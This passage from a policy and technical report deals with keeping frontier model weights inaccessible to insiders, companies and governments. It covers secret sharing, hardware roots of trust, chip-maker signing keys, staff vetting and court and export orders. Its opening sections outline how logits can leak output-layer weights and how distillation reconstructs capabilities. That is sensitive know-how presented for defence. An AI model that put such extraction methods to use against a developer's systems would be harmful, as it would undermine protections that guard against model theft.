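Even a correct program gives away some information about the model. If it returns logits, some of the weights follow from simple algebra. In its last step, a language model multiplies a list of d numbers, h, by a matrix of weights, W:

logits = W × h

Suppose the model chooses among 100,000 tokens and d is 8,000. Each answer contains 100,000 scores, but they all depend on only 8,000 underlying numbers. Someone who collects a little over 8,000 sets of scores can use this pattern to work out d and recover W, except for an unknown change of coordinates.

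Carlini and colleagues used this kind of method on commercial models in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, a 2024 paper that RAND cites. In the example, W contains 800 million weights, 0.04% of a two-trillion-parameter model. A developer can make the attack much harder by returning only tokens, or by adding small random errors to the scores, as RAND recommends at SL4. No published attack appears to have recovered all the weights of a frontier model from its answers.

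Distillation is a greater commercial threat because it does not require the original weights. RAND cites Orca, a 2023 model that Microsoft researchers trained on explanations written by GPT-4. A model trained this way has different weights but can acquire some of the original model's abilities. Hurel and colleagues therefore list "capability reconstruction" separately from model theft.

How much of a late-2026 model's ability a thief could copy through distillation is uncertain and probably varies by task. Distillation does not break the no-access rule, which concerns the weights, but it weakens the reason for the rule, since a thief who can buy enough answers may not need to steal the weights. Thiergart and colleagues therefore count a model's outputs among the assets that SL5 should protect.

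### Tests on real research work

For inference, a developer could publish the specification of f and a machine-checked proof that covers both the GPU kernels and the host program. Outsiders could check the proof without seeing the weights.

A proof about the program would not show how much f itself reveals about the weights. To measure that, the developer could train a test model and give outside teams a year to recover as many of its weights as possible, alone and by pooling their results, using every approved function, including those for fine-tuning and interpretability. The interface would be sound for practical purposes if the teams recovered a few thousand bits out of 8 trillion. If they recovered a whole layer, the developer would have to remove or restrict the function that released it.

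The developer would also have to find out whether its researchers could work this way. It could rerun every job they ran on the weights over three months through the restricted interface, recording which jobs failed, how long approval took and how much data each job returned. If almost all the jobs worked, the developer could close direct access for everyone. If half failed, it would have to grant exceptions, each of which would give somebody a way to read the weights.

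## Whether keys, signatures and staff leave anyone able to open the system

Suppose that nobody can break into the hardware and that none of the approved programs leaks the weights. Somebody may still have the authority to open the system, and an attacker who can bribe, threaten or command that person has no need to break anything. This authority can survive in three places:

- The decryption key. Whoever has it can decrypt a copy of the encrypted weights on an ordinary computer.
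- The right to approve code. Whoever has it can approve a program that outputs the weights, and the hardware will run it.
- The chip maker's signing keys. Whoever has them can sign firmware that turns off the protection, or certify a fake chip as genuine.

Any one of these may be enough to open the system. Dividing the decryption key among ten people adds little protection if a single engineer can approve a program that uses the key.

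### Dividing a key

If two people each hold half of a key and one loses their half, the key can't be recovered. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a more flexible method, threshold secret sharing, which lets any group of a chosen size recover the key from its members' shares. A smaller group learns nothing about the key.

The method works because three points determine a parabola and two do not. To divide a secret number s among five people so that any three can recover it, a computer picks two random numbers, a and b, and forms the curve

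f(x) = s + ax + bx²

The five people receive one value each, from f(1) to f(5). The secret is f(0), which nobody receives. The computer keeps only the remainder after dividing each result by a prime number, so the size of a share reveals nothing about the secret.

With the prime 101, the secret 42, a = 15 and b = 7, the shares are 64, 100, 49, 12 and 90. The first three holders can recover the secret like this:

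f(0) = 3 × 64 − 3 × 100 + 49 = −59, and −59 + 101 = 42

Other groups of three use different multipliers. If only the first two holders cooperate, every number from 0 to 100 remains equally likely, because each one fits some possible value of the third share. A faster computer would not help them. Real systems use a far larger prime.

Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of subverting each holder, independently of the others. The chance of subverting at least three of the five is

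10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086

or about 1 in 117. A higher threshold makes theft less likely but loss more likely. The table assumes that each holder also has a 10% chance of losing a share.

| Shares needed, out of five | Chance that an attacker gets the key | Chance that the owner loses the key |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 2 | 8.1% | 0.046% |
| 3 | 0.86% | 0.86% |
| 4 | 0.046% | 8.1% |
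| 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

These figures depend on the assumption of independence. An employer can give all five holders the same order, and so can a government if all five live in the same country. If there is a 5% chance that somebody with power over all five uses it, the risk of theft with a threshold of three rises from 0.86% to about 5.8%. Choosing holders from different companies and countries reduces this risk. To meet the one-organisation rule, a developer must ensure that no single organisation controls three shares.

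The method also protects the key only while it is divided. The computer that creates the shares holds the whole key, and so does any computer that later reassembles it, unless both steps take place inside an HSM. Thiergart and colleagues allow organisations to enforce joint approval either by splitting the key cryptographically or by using approval software. Splitting is stronger, because with approval software the whole key exists somewhere and an administrator may be able to bypass the approval step.

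Secret sharing prevents any one person from opening the system alone, but a large enough group of keyholders can still open it together. In a three-of-five system, any three keyholders can do so. A different threshold changes how many people must cooperate, but there is always a group that can open the system.

### A key that nobody holds

The no-access rule requires a key that hardware generates and never releases. RAND already asks for such a key at SL4. At SL5 it adds an "irrecoverable key policy", under which there is no spare key, no retrieval system and no one who can grant an exception, so if the key is lost, the data are permanently lost.

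This policy satisfies the no-access rule only when the developer combines it with a key that no person has ever had. By itself, the policy rules out a second way in, but a person who knows the only password can still get in.

If nobody can open the system, the developer may lose its own model. Suppose it keeps the model in three sealed devices at different sites, and each has a 2% chance of failing in a given year before anyone can replace it. If the failures were independent, the chance of all three failing in the same year would be 1 in 125,000. The real risk is higher, because one faulty update or false tamper alarm could make all three erase their keys at once. A developer that still has its code and training data could train the model again, at great expense. For a model that is dangerous in the wrong hands, risking its loss is probably better than risking its theft, because nobody can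 undo a theft.

A device that is wearing out also has to pass the weights to a new one. It can check the new device's attestation and send the weights directly, so that no person handles the key. But it relies on the chip maker's certificate to tell a real successor from a fake one, so the system depends on the maker's keys even though the developer has given up its own.

A developer could remove most of the risk of loss by keeping an emergency copy and dividing its key among trusted people, but those people could then open the copy together.

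### Who can approve new code

A key that never leaves the hardware still serves whatever program the hardware trusts. Much depends on how the hardware identifies that program. Intel's SGX offers two ways to store a secret between sessions:

- It can tie the secret to the program's exact fingerprint. No other program can then read it, including a corrected version of the same program, unless the old version has a function for handing it over.
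- It can tie the secret to whoever signed the program. Any program with the same signer can then read it, which makes updates easy and gives the signer the power to release the weights.

Developers usually want to be able to update the system, so they try to control the signer. From SL3 upwards, RAND requires at least two people to approve changes to sensitive code, and stresses that nobody should be able to bypass this, for example by forcing a change through or editing the files directly. Staff must also renew their access permissions regularly. These rules stop a lone engineer, but two who agree can still approve a program that outputs the weights. If the approvers come from separate companies, the arrangement can satisfy the one-organisation rule.

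An enforced delay gives other people time to object. At SL4, RAND suggests waiting at least 24 hours between proposing a change and approving it, because an attacker who controls several employees' devices might otherwise do both overnight. If 20 colleagues look at a change and each has an independent 10% chance of spotting a hidden leak, the chance that at least one does is about 88%.

But a delay only helps if the people who spot the problem can block the change. RAND also describes the delay as a software limitation, so an administrator of the review system might be able to shorten it. The delay would be harder to shorten if the chip itself waited a fixed time before accepting a newly signed program.

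Public logs also let outsiders monitor the software a system runs. The best-known example is Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which runs AI models for iPhones and other Apple devices. Apple records the fingerprint of every production release in a log that nobody can edit without detection, and publishes the software for researchers to inspect. A user's device sends data only to servers that attest to running software in the log, so Apple can't secretly send one user's data to a special version that is missing from it.

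A log is less useful on its own for weights. If Apple logged a malicious release, researchers might find the problem within days and users could stop sending new data, but a malicious program with access to a model's weights for one day might already have copied them. The hardware holding the weights would have to check the log itself and give outsiders enough time to read the code before running it, and somebody outside the developer would need a veto. The developer and whoever held the veto could still agree to release the weights, but they would have to do so in public.

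Only code that nobody can replace fully removes the ability to open the system. RAND comes close to suggesting this for the hardware that handles outside requests at SL4. It mentions field-programmable gate arrays, whose circuits an engineer can reconfigure, and chips with permanent circuits for especially stable interfaces. This would be much harder for the program that runs the model, because developers keep improving it and a serious bug would be permanent. A compromise is to make only the limit on outgoing data permanent. New code could then leak weights no faster than the limit allows, no matter who signed it.

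### The chip makers' signing keys

The makers of secure chips hold firmware keys, which sign the software built into the chip, and attestation root keys, which certify that each chip's identity key is genuine. NVIDIA holds both kinds for its GPUs, and Intel and AMD hold both for their host processors.

Someone with NVIDIA's firmware key could sign a version that lets the host read the protected memory, and the data centre operator could load it at the next reset. The GPU would report an unfamiliar fingerprint, and a key service that rejects unfamiliar fingerprints would not send the key that decrypts the weights. But NVIDIA also publishes the list of expected firmware fingerprints, and a service that relies on this list alone would accept any version NVIDIA added to it. A developer can keep its own list, but has little basis for judging a new version while the source code is closed.

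The attestation root key would be more powerful. Its holder could certify a key pair on an ordinary computer as if it belonged to a real GPU, then report whatever fingerprint the key service checks for. This has the same effect as the forged attestations described earlier, without touching a chip. The developer's best defence is to record the public key of every chip on delivery and accept only those chips.

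A confidential virtual machine with an NVIDIA GPU depends on both NVIDIA and the maker of the host processor, and neither company checks the other. A leak of either company's keys can expose the weights. If each company had a 1% chance of losing control of its keys, the risk to the developer would be about 2%. Google designs its own accelerators, so a single organisation controls both the TPU's keys and the weights.

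Pattern Labs and Anthropic list among the service provider's duties a guarantee that the private key behind the root of trust has not leaked. A cloud company that buys its chips from NVIDIA and Intel can only pass on their assurances. Thiergart and colleagues would require firmware signed by the chip maker, which would make the system depend even more on that company. They would also extend staff vetting to outside suppliers who work on critical components. This protects against a bad employee at the chip maker, but not against the company itself or a government that can order it to sign firmware.

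Hackers have stolen signing keys from companies. In 2022 the hacking group Lapsus$ broke into NVIDIA and leaked two of its certificates for signing Windows software, which criminals then used to sign malware. Both certificates had expired, and neither was for signing GPU firmware. In 2023 another group leaked keys from the computer maker MSI, including some that Intel processors in MSI's products use to check start-up software. The processors check those keys against permanent fuses, so MSI could not simply replace them.

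Chip designers can reduce the maker's power to open the system. A chip can compute its storage key from an internal secret and the fingerprint of its firmware. If somebody loads altered firmware, the chip computes a different key and cannot decrypt the stored weights. The internal secret should come from a noise source inside the chip, so that no copy remains at the factory.

CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Hardware Specification* describes an open root of trust with some of these features, for other companies to build into data centre chips. Outsiders can inspect its design, unlike NVIDIA's. When someone puts the chip into debug mode, the hardware clears its secrets, so an engineer with debugging equipment finds only dummy values. Caliptra also lets a chip's owner require its own signature on firmware alongside the manufacturer's. Then neither can change the firmware alone, but they can still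 change it together.

### If a signature algorithm fails

Everything above assumes that nobody can forge a signature without the key. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, so better software cannot repair them. They do not affect the post-quantum standards of the US standards institute NIST, which are designed to withstand quantum computers and rest on different mathematical problems.

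Anthropic and OpenAI see no immediate threat to the public and have not named the algorithms. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA have all used elliptic-curve signatures for attestation, but outsiders cannot tell whether these are among the affected algorithms. If they were, an attacker who knew the attack might be able to forge a chip maker's signature without stealing the signing key, so dividing that key among a hundred honest people would not help.

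A future way to break the encryption could also expose keys sent before it was discovered. In the exchange described earlier, the key service encrypts the key to the weights with a public key from the TEE. Someone could record that message, copy the encrypted weights, and keep both until the encryption could be broken. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*, reports the NSA's warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted communications. Shamir's method is safe from this kind of discovery, because fewer shares than the threshold contain no information about the secret.

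The NSA also warned that some equipment on sale today may be impossible to secure later. Accelerators are a plausible example, since a chip usually checks its first piece of firmware with circuits and permanent code that cannot be updated. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that the agency wants operators of national security systems to be able to swap one algorithm for another. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their systems to post-quantum methods in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended, but they cannot rebuild the chips they have already bought.

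The no-access rule conflicts with the need to replace broken algorithms. A sealed device is safest from its owners when nobody can update it, but it then has to keep using its original algorithms. A procedure for replacing a broken algorithm carries the same risk as any other update procedure. The best current answer is to build two unrelated algorithms into the chip and require valid signatures from both, so that an attacker would have to break both. Designers already have the parts, since the Caliptra specification includes circuits for elliptic-curve signatures and for ML-DSA, one of NIST's post-quantum standards.

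### How many people, and who watches them

Until developers have such devices, staff will have some form of access. RAND's SL3 limits of 50 people with direct access and 20 who may make copies are easier to judge with some arithmetic. Suppose each person has a 1% chance of being a spy or giving in to pressure, and any two can act together:

| People with access | Possible pairs | Chance of at least one subverted person | Chance of at least two |
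|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,225 | 39% | 8.9% |
| 20 | 190 | 18% | 1.7% |
| 10 | 45 | 9.6% | 0.4% |

The 1% figure is only an illustration, but the pattern supports the experts who wanted to cut the number of people with access to the low tens. A two-person rule reduces the risk in a group of any size, and it works much better in a small one. Two subverted people also have to find each other, unless the same intelligence service recruited both.

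Supervision adds more protection. At SL4, RAND wants guards and electronic systems to prevent even a pair of people from reaching the machines without further approval. At SL5, the ban on working alone covers everyone, however senior. Watching colleagues can work. RAND cites a US Defense Department report on employees convicted of taking data. In almost 40% of cases, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. In the rest, nobody had noticed anything or nobody had said so.

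Senior managers are harder to guard against because they can pressure the people who are supposed to supervise them. RAND proposes giving the security team a veto over decisions that weaken security, vetting investors who might apply pressure, and telling employees how to alert the FBI to suspicious access if a senior official is involved. These measures make an improper order riskier to give, but the organisation as a whole can still decide to open the system.

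### Clearances without a government

The Task Force's standard sorts every job at a developer into one of five Sensitivity Levels (SenLs), which Thiergart and colleagues describe as the closest a private company can get to government clearances.

| Level | Main obligations |
|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | An ordinary confidentiality agreement and acceptance of monitoring |
| SenL-3 | Reports of foreign contacts, and limits on second jobs |
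| SenL-4 | Notice of travel, acceptance of joint approval, and interviews with the employee and referees |
| SenL-5 | Special rules for custodians of the weights, and restrictions after leaving the company |

Everyone fills in a long disclosure form modelled on the one the US government uses for clearances. The company repeats its checks every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. RAND, however, wants extensive screening every six months for anyone with access to the weights.

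Only people at SenL-5 may enter the protected areas unescorted, and a SenL-5 custodian must escort everyone else, including visiting technicians. Two authorised people must be present at all times. But when two people jointly authorise an operation on the weights, the second may have passed less thorough vetting than the SenL-5 custodian.

A company cannot search intelligence files or compel a foreign bank to answer questions, and the law limits what it may ask its own staff. Thiergart and colleagues accept that private vetting is inherently limited and leave open whether it is enough for SL5. Revised guidance in the SL5 Task Force's *PS-3 Personnel Screening* lets a developer either use SenLs or partner with a government that investigates staff under its own powers. The partnership gives the strongest assurance against foreign spies, but it also gives the government a say in who guards the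 weights, which matters to anyone who wants to keep the state out too.

Under the standard, the developer's own chief security officer or site security manager also certifies that the protected rooms meet the rules, whereas government officials certify rooms that hold secret intelligence. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether such self-certification provides meaningful assurance.

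### Root keys and nuclear weapons

Certificate authorities and nuclear forces have relied on joint control for decades. A certificate authority creates its root key in a ceremony where several trusted employees follow a written script while an auditor watches or a camera records them. An HSM generates the key, and the staff divide the power to activate the key among several smart cards. ICANN, which manages the internet's naming system, holds similar ceremonies for the key at the top of that system. Three of seven card holders must attend before the HSM signs anything.

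In 2011 hackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority that kept its keys in hardware security modules (HSMs). Without extracting the keys, they took over the computers that sent requests to the HSMs and obtained at least 531 false certificates, including one for Google that somebody then used to spy on people in Iran. In the equivalent attack on an AI developer, a thief would leave the key in its sealed device and get an approved program to misuse it.

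Joint control can also fail by locking everyone out. In February 2020 ICANN postponed a ceremony because one of its safes would not open. The delay lasted only a few days, and ICANN had a second site.

US rules for nuclear weapons require two authorised people whenever anyone has access to a weapon, and each must be able to recognise a mistake or forbidden act by the other. In August 2007 an Air Force crew at Minot, North Dakota, mistakenly loaded six nuclear-armed missiles onto a bomber. The bomber flew them to Louisiana, and nobody noticed the error for about 36 hours because several teams in a row had skipped their checks. Each team apparently assumed that another had done the work, so the layers of protection were not independent.

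A cheating scandal at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana is even more relevant to collusion. In 2014 the Air Force implicated 92 officers, about half the base's nuclear launch force, in cheating on proficiency tests. Some had shared answers, and others had known and kept quiet. All had passed the military's Personnel Reliability Program, which RAND recommends as a model for staff with direct access to weights. Cheating on a test is far less serious than stealing a weapon, but the case shows how colleagues under the same pressure can start to cover for one another.

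Neither precedent tests the no-access rule. Nuclear forces must be able to launch when the president gives a valid order, so their rules leave the power with a group. Certificate authorities keep backups of their root keys, and the industry's rules allow staff to restore them under joint control. Both precedents therefore support the one-person rule, which has worked well most of the time. RAND's irrecoverable key policy goes further than either.

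### A trial in which everyone cooperates

A developer could find out who is able to open its system without hiring a single hacker. It would load a dummy model of random numbers and ask the people with authority over the system to get the weights out by using that authority. The trial would have four stages, each with more people:

1. Each administrator, key holder and executive tries alone.
2. The developer's whole staff tries together, with the chief executive's support.
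3. The data centre operator joins in.
4. The chip makers join in and sign whatever firmware or certificates the others request.

If the first stage fails to recover the weights, the system meets the authority part of the one-person rule. The one-organisation rule also requires the second stage to fail, along with separate attempts by the operator and by each chip maker. The no-access rule requires all four stages to fail. On current accelerators, the last stage would probably succeed because the maker's firmware controls access to memory that holds unencrypted weights.

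The developer should then test whether it can maintain the system without giving anyone a way to read the dummy weights. It would destroy one of the devices, replace a signature algorithm and correct a bug in the approved program. If it failed, it would have to either keep some power to change the system, which would leave a group of people able to open it, or accept that it might one day have to train the model again.

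## Whether the law permits a system its own operator cannot open

If any group of people can open a system, a court or a government can try to order them to open it. How much the hardware helps depends on what the order demands. It may demand something the company already has, such as a key or a file, or something the company could build, such as a program that outputs the weights. A company that has no key cannot hand one over, but it may still be able to build a way in.

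### The iPhone order of 2016

After the terrorist attack in San Bernardino, California, in December 2015, the FBI had a warrant to search an iPhone that one of the attackers had used, but could not unlock it. In February 2016 a federal court ordered Apple to help. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Court-Ordered Access to Smart Phones*, the order required Apple to write software for that one phone that would allow unlimited guesses at the passcode, accept them electronically and remove the delays between them. The FBI could then have tried all 10,000 four-digit passcodes in about 13 minutes.

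The court asked Apple for its signature rather than a key, because Apple had no key and an iPhone starts only with software that Apple has signed. In the *Apple iPhone Access Motion to Compel* (2016), government lawyers argued that Apple "retains the technical ability to comply" and should therefore obey. A developer that can sign new programs for its protected hardware is in much the same position.

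The court relied on the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets federal courts issue orders they need to make their other decisions effective. In 1977 the Supreme Court had used the Act to make a telephone company help record the numbers a suspect dialled, but it said courts could not impose "unreasonable burdens". The company already used such recorders for billing, whereas Apple would have had to create software that weakened its own product. Lawyers disagreed about whether damage to Apple's wider business counted as a burden.

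No appeal court decided the matter. On 28 March 2016 the US Department of Justice told the court in its *Government's Status Report* that the government had got into the phone without Apple, and the court cancelled its order. A month earlier, a magistrate judge in a New York drug case had ruled that the Act did not authorise similar help. The government appealed, but the case ended when somebody supplied the passcode, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re Order Requiring Apple Inc. to Assist*. It is therefore untested whether a US court can make a developer sign a program that releases its weights.

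Congress has been more cautious about requiring companies to build in access for the police. A 1994 law makes telephone carriers design their networks so that the police can tap them, but it excludes "information services", which probably include AI developers. Even a carrier need not decrypt a customer's messages unless it supplied the encryption and has the means to undo it.

### Britain's notice to Apple

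British law more openly allows the government to order companies to change their services. Under section 253 of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the government can give a company a technical capability notice, which can require changes that help investigators, as Schneier (2026) reports in *UK Forced to Admit it Served Apple with a Secret Decryption Order*.

Apple received a notice from the British government that affected Advanced Data Protection, an optional feature that keeps the keys to a customer's iCloud data on the customer's own devices. Apple has no copy of those keys, so it cannot read the data even when it receives a lawful request. The government demanded that Apple retain the ability to read iCloud accounts, according to *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026). Apple withdrew the feature from British users in February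 2025 and challenged the government before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court for national security cases.

The government objected because Apple had nothing to hand over. Designing a system without keys does not protect its operator from a state that can regulate the design.

The government at first wanted to keep even the existence of Apple's claim secret. On 19 November 2026, tribunal judges Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026) confirmed that Apple had received a notice. The contents of the notice remain secret, and the tribunal has not yet considered whether the notice is lawful. *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026) reports that a hearing is likely in the first half of 2027.

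These notices are meant to help investigators obtain communications and other data. An AI company that carries its users' messages might come under the Act, and a notice could then require it to keep users' conversations readable. The company could comply without anyone being able to read the weights. Nobody has tested whether a notice could require access to the weights.

### The Defense Production Act and national security orders

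The main US law for directing private industry is the Defense Production Act of 1950, much of which Congress has to renew periodically. It lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence, and make companies fill government orders before those of other customers.

Under the Commerce Department's rules, a company may reject a priority order for an item it does not supply. A developer that sells its model's answers but never copies of the weights could argue that the government can use priority orders only to get answers. The power to allocate facilities is broader and might support a demand to use the developer's data centre. Both arguments are untested for AI models.

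The Act also lets the government demand information. In October 2023 President Biden used this power to make developers report who possessed the weights of their largest models and how they protected those weights. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. A developer could file such reports without being able to read the weights.

National security orders mostly concern records and communications. The FBI uses national security letters to obtain certain customer and financial records. Under section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the government can direct communications companies to help collect the messages of foreigners abroad. Congress did not design either power for obtaining model weights, and using either one that way would be new.

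For military systems, the government can rely on contracts. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system the armed forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's approval. A sealed device would partly suit this policy, because its developer could not alter it remotely. But the memorandum also calls for systems to be controllable, meaning that someone can monitor them and take corrective action. The military could switch off a sealed device that misbehaved, but nobody could repair the model inside.

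### What each design leaves to hand over

The table assumes that the hardware works and that the state has the legal power to give both kinds of order.

| Design | Result of an order to hand over | Result of an order to build |
|---|---|---|
| The developer has the key or an unencrypted copy | The state gets the weights | Not needed |
| The hardware has the key, and the developer approves programs | The state gets encrypted files | The developer signs a program that outputs the weights |
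| The hardware has the key, and organisations in several countries must approve programs | The state gets encrypted files | The state gets the weights only if it can compel enough of the approvers |
| A sealed device accepts no new code, and no other copy exists | The state gets a device that performs only its fixed functions | The state gets nothing from existing devices, but may get a way into later ones |

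The sealed device is the only design in which the developer has nothing to sign and nothing useful to hand over. In the two middle designs, the state could also order the chip maker to sign firmware that exposes the memory. If the developer and chip maker are in different countries, either government may therefore be able to force access to the weights.

A state that seized a sealed device could still try to break it open, as the US government did with the iPhone. If it succeeded, legal protection would do little to keep the weights inaccessible.

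### Control over use without the weights

In June 2026 the US government cut off access to two AI models without taking possession of their weights. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could access Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) reports that the letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. It could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched off both models for everybody.

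On 26 June the department exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the rule for Mythos. It lifted all the controls on 30 June. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. The department said it could reimpose the controls.

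The legal basis for the controls was weak in places. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls it novel to treat remote use of a model as an export. The Commerce Department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet was not an export if no code or technology changed hands. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests the department lacked that power. A customer with staff in Canada sued, but the department lifted the controls within three weeks, so the courts may never settle the question.

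A sealed device would have made no difference, because the letter restricted who could use the models. It might help with an older US export rule, under which releasing controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. Weights are not released to employees who cannot read them, so a developer might need fewer licences for its staff. It would lose that advantage if the government again treated every use of a model as a release.

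### Duties to secure the weights and to let others in

None of the main AI laws in California, New York and the European Union appears to forbid a system that its operator cannot open, and none requires one.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from theft by insiders and outsiders. The law sets no minimum level of security, but a developer that breaks its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, so a published promise that nobody can reach the weights would be enforceable. Developers must also report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days, although a theft of weights counts only if it leads to death or injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also relies on published frameworks but requires incident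 reports within 72 hours.

The EU's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models and the facilities that house them. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which includes protecting unreleased weights during use with confidential computing, "as appropriate". This is the closest any of these rules comes to requiring the hardware described here. The code still allows authorised people to access the weights, so it does not require making them inaccessible to everyone.

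US technical standards may move the same way. In August 2026 NIST published a draft on AI data centre security that discusses confidential computing and hardware roots of trust. NIST left the security of buildings and staff to a related project. The law firm Wiley writes in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) that the finished guidance, though voluntary, may become part of federal contracts.

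A sealed system could conflict with duties to admit inspectors. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model and request access through the developer's ordinary interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". An inspector could put test questions to a sealed device and read source code supplied by the developer, but could not examine individual weights. Whether the Commission would accept that as an excuse is untested. A careful developer would agree on the tests with regulators before sealing the device, and build in the functions those tests need.

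In the United States, early government access to new models is voluntary. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* describes a June 2026 order that asks developers to share certain models with the government up to 30 days before other partners get them. Government testers could use a model with sealed weights unless they insisted on their own copy.

US companies must also preserve relevant evidence once they can reasonably expect a lawsuit. A developer facing a copyright claim over its training data might breach this duty if it destroyed the only readable copy of a model, even if its security policy called for that. Sealing the model before any dispute arose, or with the court's agreement, would be safer.

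### What the law allows in vetting staff

The law limits how far a private employer can investigate its staff. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that a developer might obtain stronger vetting through classified contracts, information sharing with the government, or a new statute.

California matters most because most leading US developers are headquartered there. Its Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act applies when an employer hires an outside firm to investigate someone's character or background. The employer must describe the inquiry, get written consent and let the person request a copy of the report. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* quotes a counter-espionage specialist who told the US Senate that these duties can prevent checks for foreign influence, because a company should not show a candidate its counterintelligence assessment.

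The law also restricts monitoring after a person is hired. According to the consultancy KPMG, Illinois requires employers to get informed consent before collecting biometric data, such as fingerprints from door scanners, and to publish a policy on how long they keep it. California requires companies to disclose what biometric data they collect, and its privacy law lets employees ask to see much of the data their employer holds on them. The SL5 Task Force lists as open questions whether its monitoring is feasible in these two states and how to screen foreign citizens to an equivalent standard.

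The law also limits other parts of the Task Force's plan. The plan's highest clearance restricts people after they leave the company, but California generally does not enforce agreements not to work for a competitor. A developer there could still bind a former custodian of the weights to secrecy. Federal law bars most private employers from using lie detectors to screen staff, while intelligence agencies use them routinely.

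Foreign staff are too important to exclude. *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites an estimate that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad. It recommends examining a person's contacts and conduct instead of nationality, as US arms export rules already do in some cases. Federal law lets employers reject people who fail security requirements imposed by a statute or presidential order, even where discrimination law might otherwise protect them. A developer's private clearance scheme would probably not qualify for this exception.

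Government help could remove some of these obstacles. NSPM-11 directs security agencies to form partnerships with willing AI companies and lists help with vetting as one option. *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* proposes that the government give the developer only a recommendation, without sharing the intelligence behind it. Congress could also override the California disclosure rules for a few sensitive jobs. Either change would make the one-person rule safer.

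### Who certifies the building

The Task Force lets a developer certify its own protected rooms because private work mostly cannot get government accreditation. Intelligence agencies accredit such rooms for organisations that handle classified information, and the US government can generally classify only information that it owns, controls or commissioned. Weights that a company trains for its own business do not normally qualify. A developer could become eligible for accreditation by taking on a classified contract, but the accreditation would cover the work under that contract and not automatically the developer's other models.

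A company that certifies itself has a reason to overlook faults that are expensive to fix. It could hire an independent inspector to check the walls, shielding and alarms against the same published specifications, but a private inspector would lack the secret intelligence about current spying methods that a government inspector may have. Government accreditation, however, would bring state officials into the building.

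### Custody shared between companies or states

If a key is split between organisations in different countries, one government's order may not be enough to open the system, but a badly written contract can undo this protection. In US civil cases, a company must produce relevant material in its "possession, custody, or control", and control generally includes a legal right to obtain something on demand. If the developer could recall the other organisation's share at any time, a court might order the developer to recall it. The other organisation therefore needs its own right to refuse.

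Keeping the share in a foreign branch would not help much. Since 2018, US law has explicitly required communications providers to produce customer data they control, even when it is stored abroad, and a court might take a similar approach to keys. The holder should be a company that the developer does not own and that is outside the jurisdiction of the developer's government.

The contract would also have to settle:

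- which requests each holder may approve, and how long the others have to object
- what a holder must do when it receives a government order
- who takes over a share if its holder goes bankrupt or the developer buys it
- who bears the loss if a holder loses its share and nobody can recover the model
- which country's courts decide disputes

Secret orders are the hardest of these to handle, because a holder might be forbidden to warn the others even if the contract requires a warning. The hardware could instead record every use of a share in a log that all the holders can read. They would then see that somebody had approved an unusual program, even if that person could not explain why.

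Software companies already use a related arrangement called escrow, in which a neutral firm keeps a supplier's source code and releases it to customers if the supplier fails. A custodian of weights would instead mostly have to refuse requests for access.

States would need a treaty, because a government can override a private contract by passing a law. International agreements already protect some property on another country's soil. Estonia keeps copies of important state data in Luxembourg under a 2017 agreement that gives the servers protection similar to an embassy's. The International Atomic Energy Agency stores a reserve of low-enriched uranium that it owns in Kazakhstan, under an agreement with the Kazakh government. In both cases the owner can still use its property freely, so a treaty based on the no-access rule would have to bind the owners as well.

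No published treaty text appears to set out joint custody of model weights. The nearest detailed work, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), examines how rival states could inspect each other's large AI projects without seeing the models. It suggests requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action that the chips carry out, so that no state could abuse the system alone. Because a state has little reason to trust a chip from its rival's suppliers, the paper also recommends that states develop openly inspectable designs for confidential computing and tamper protection, hardware that joint custody would also need.

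Finally, the treaty would have to deal with a host country that breaks it. The machines could erase the weights if soldiers entered the building, so the host would not get the weights by seizing the machines. But it could still destroy the model, so the other members would need a second sealed copy in another country.
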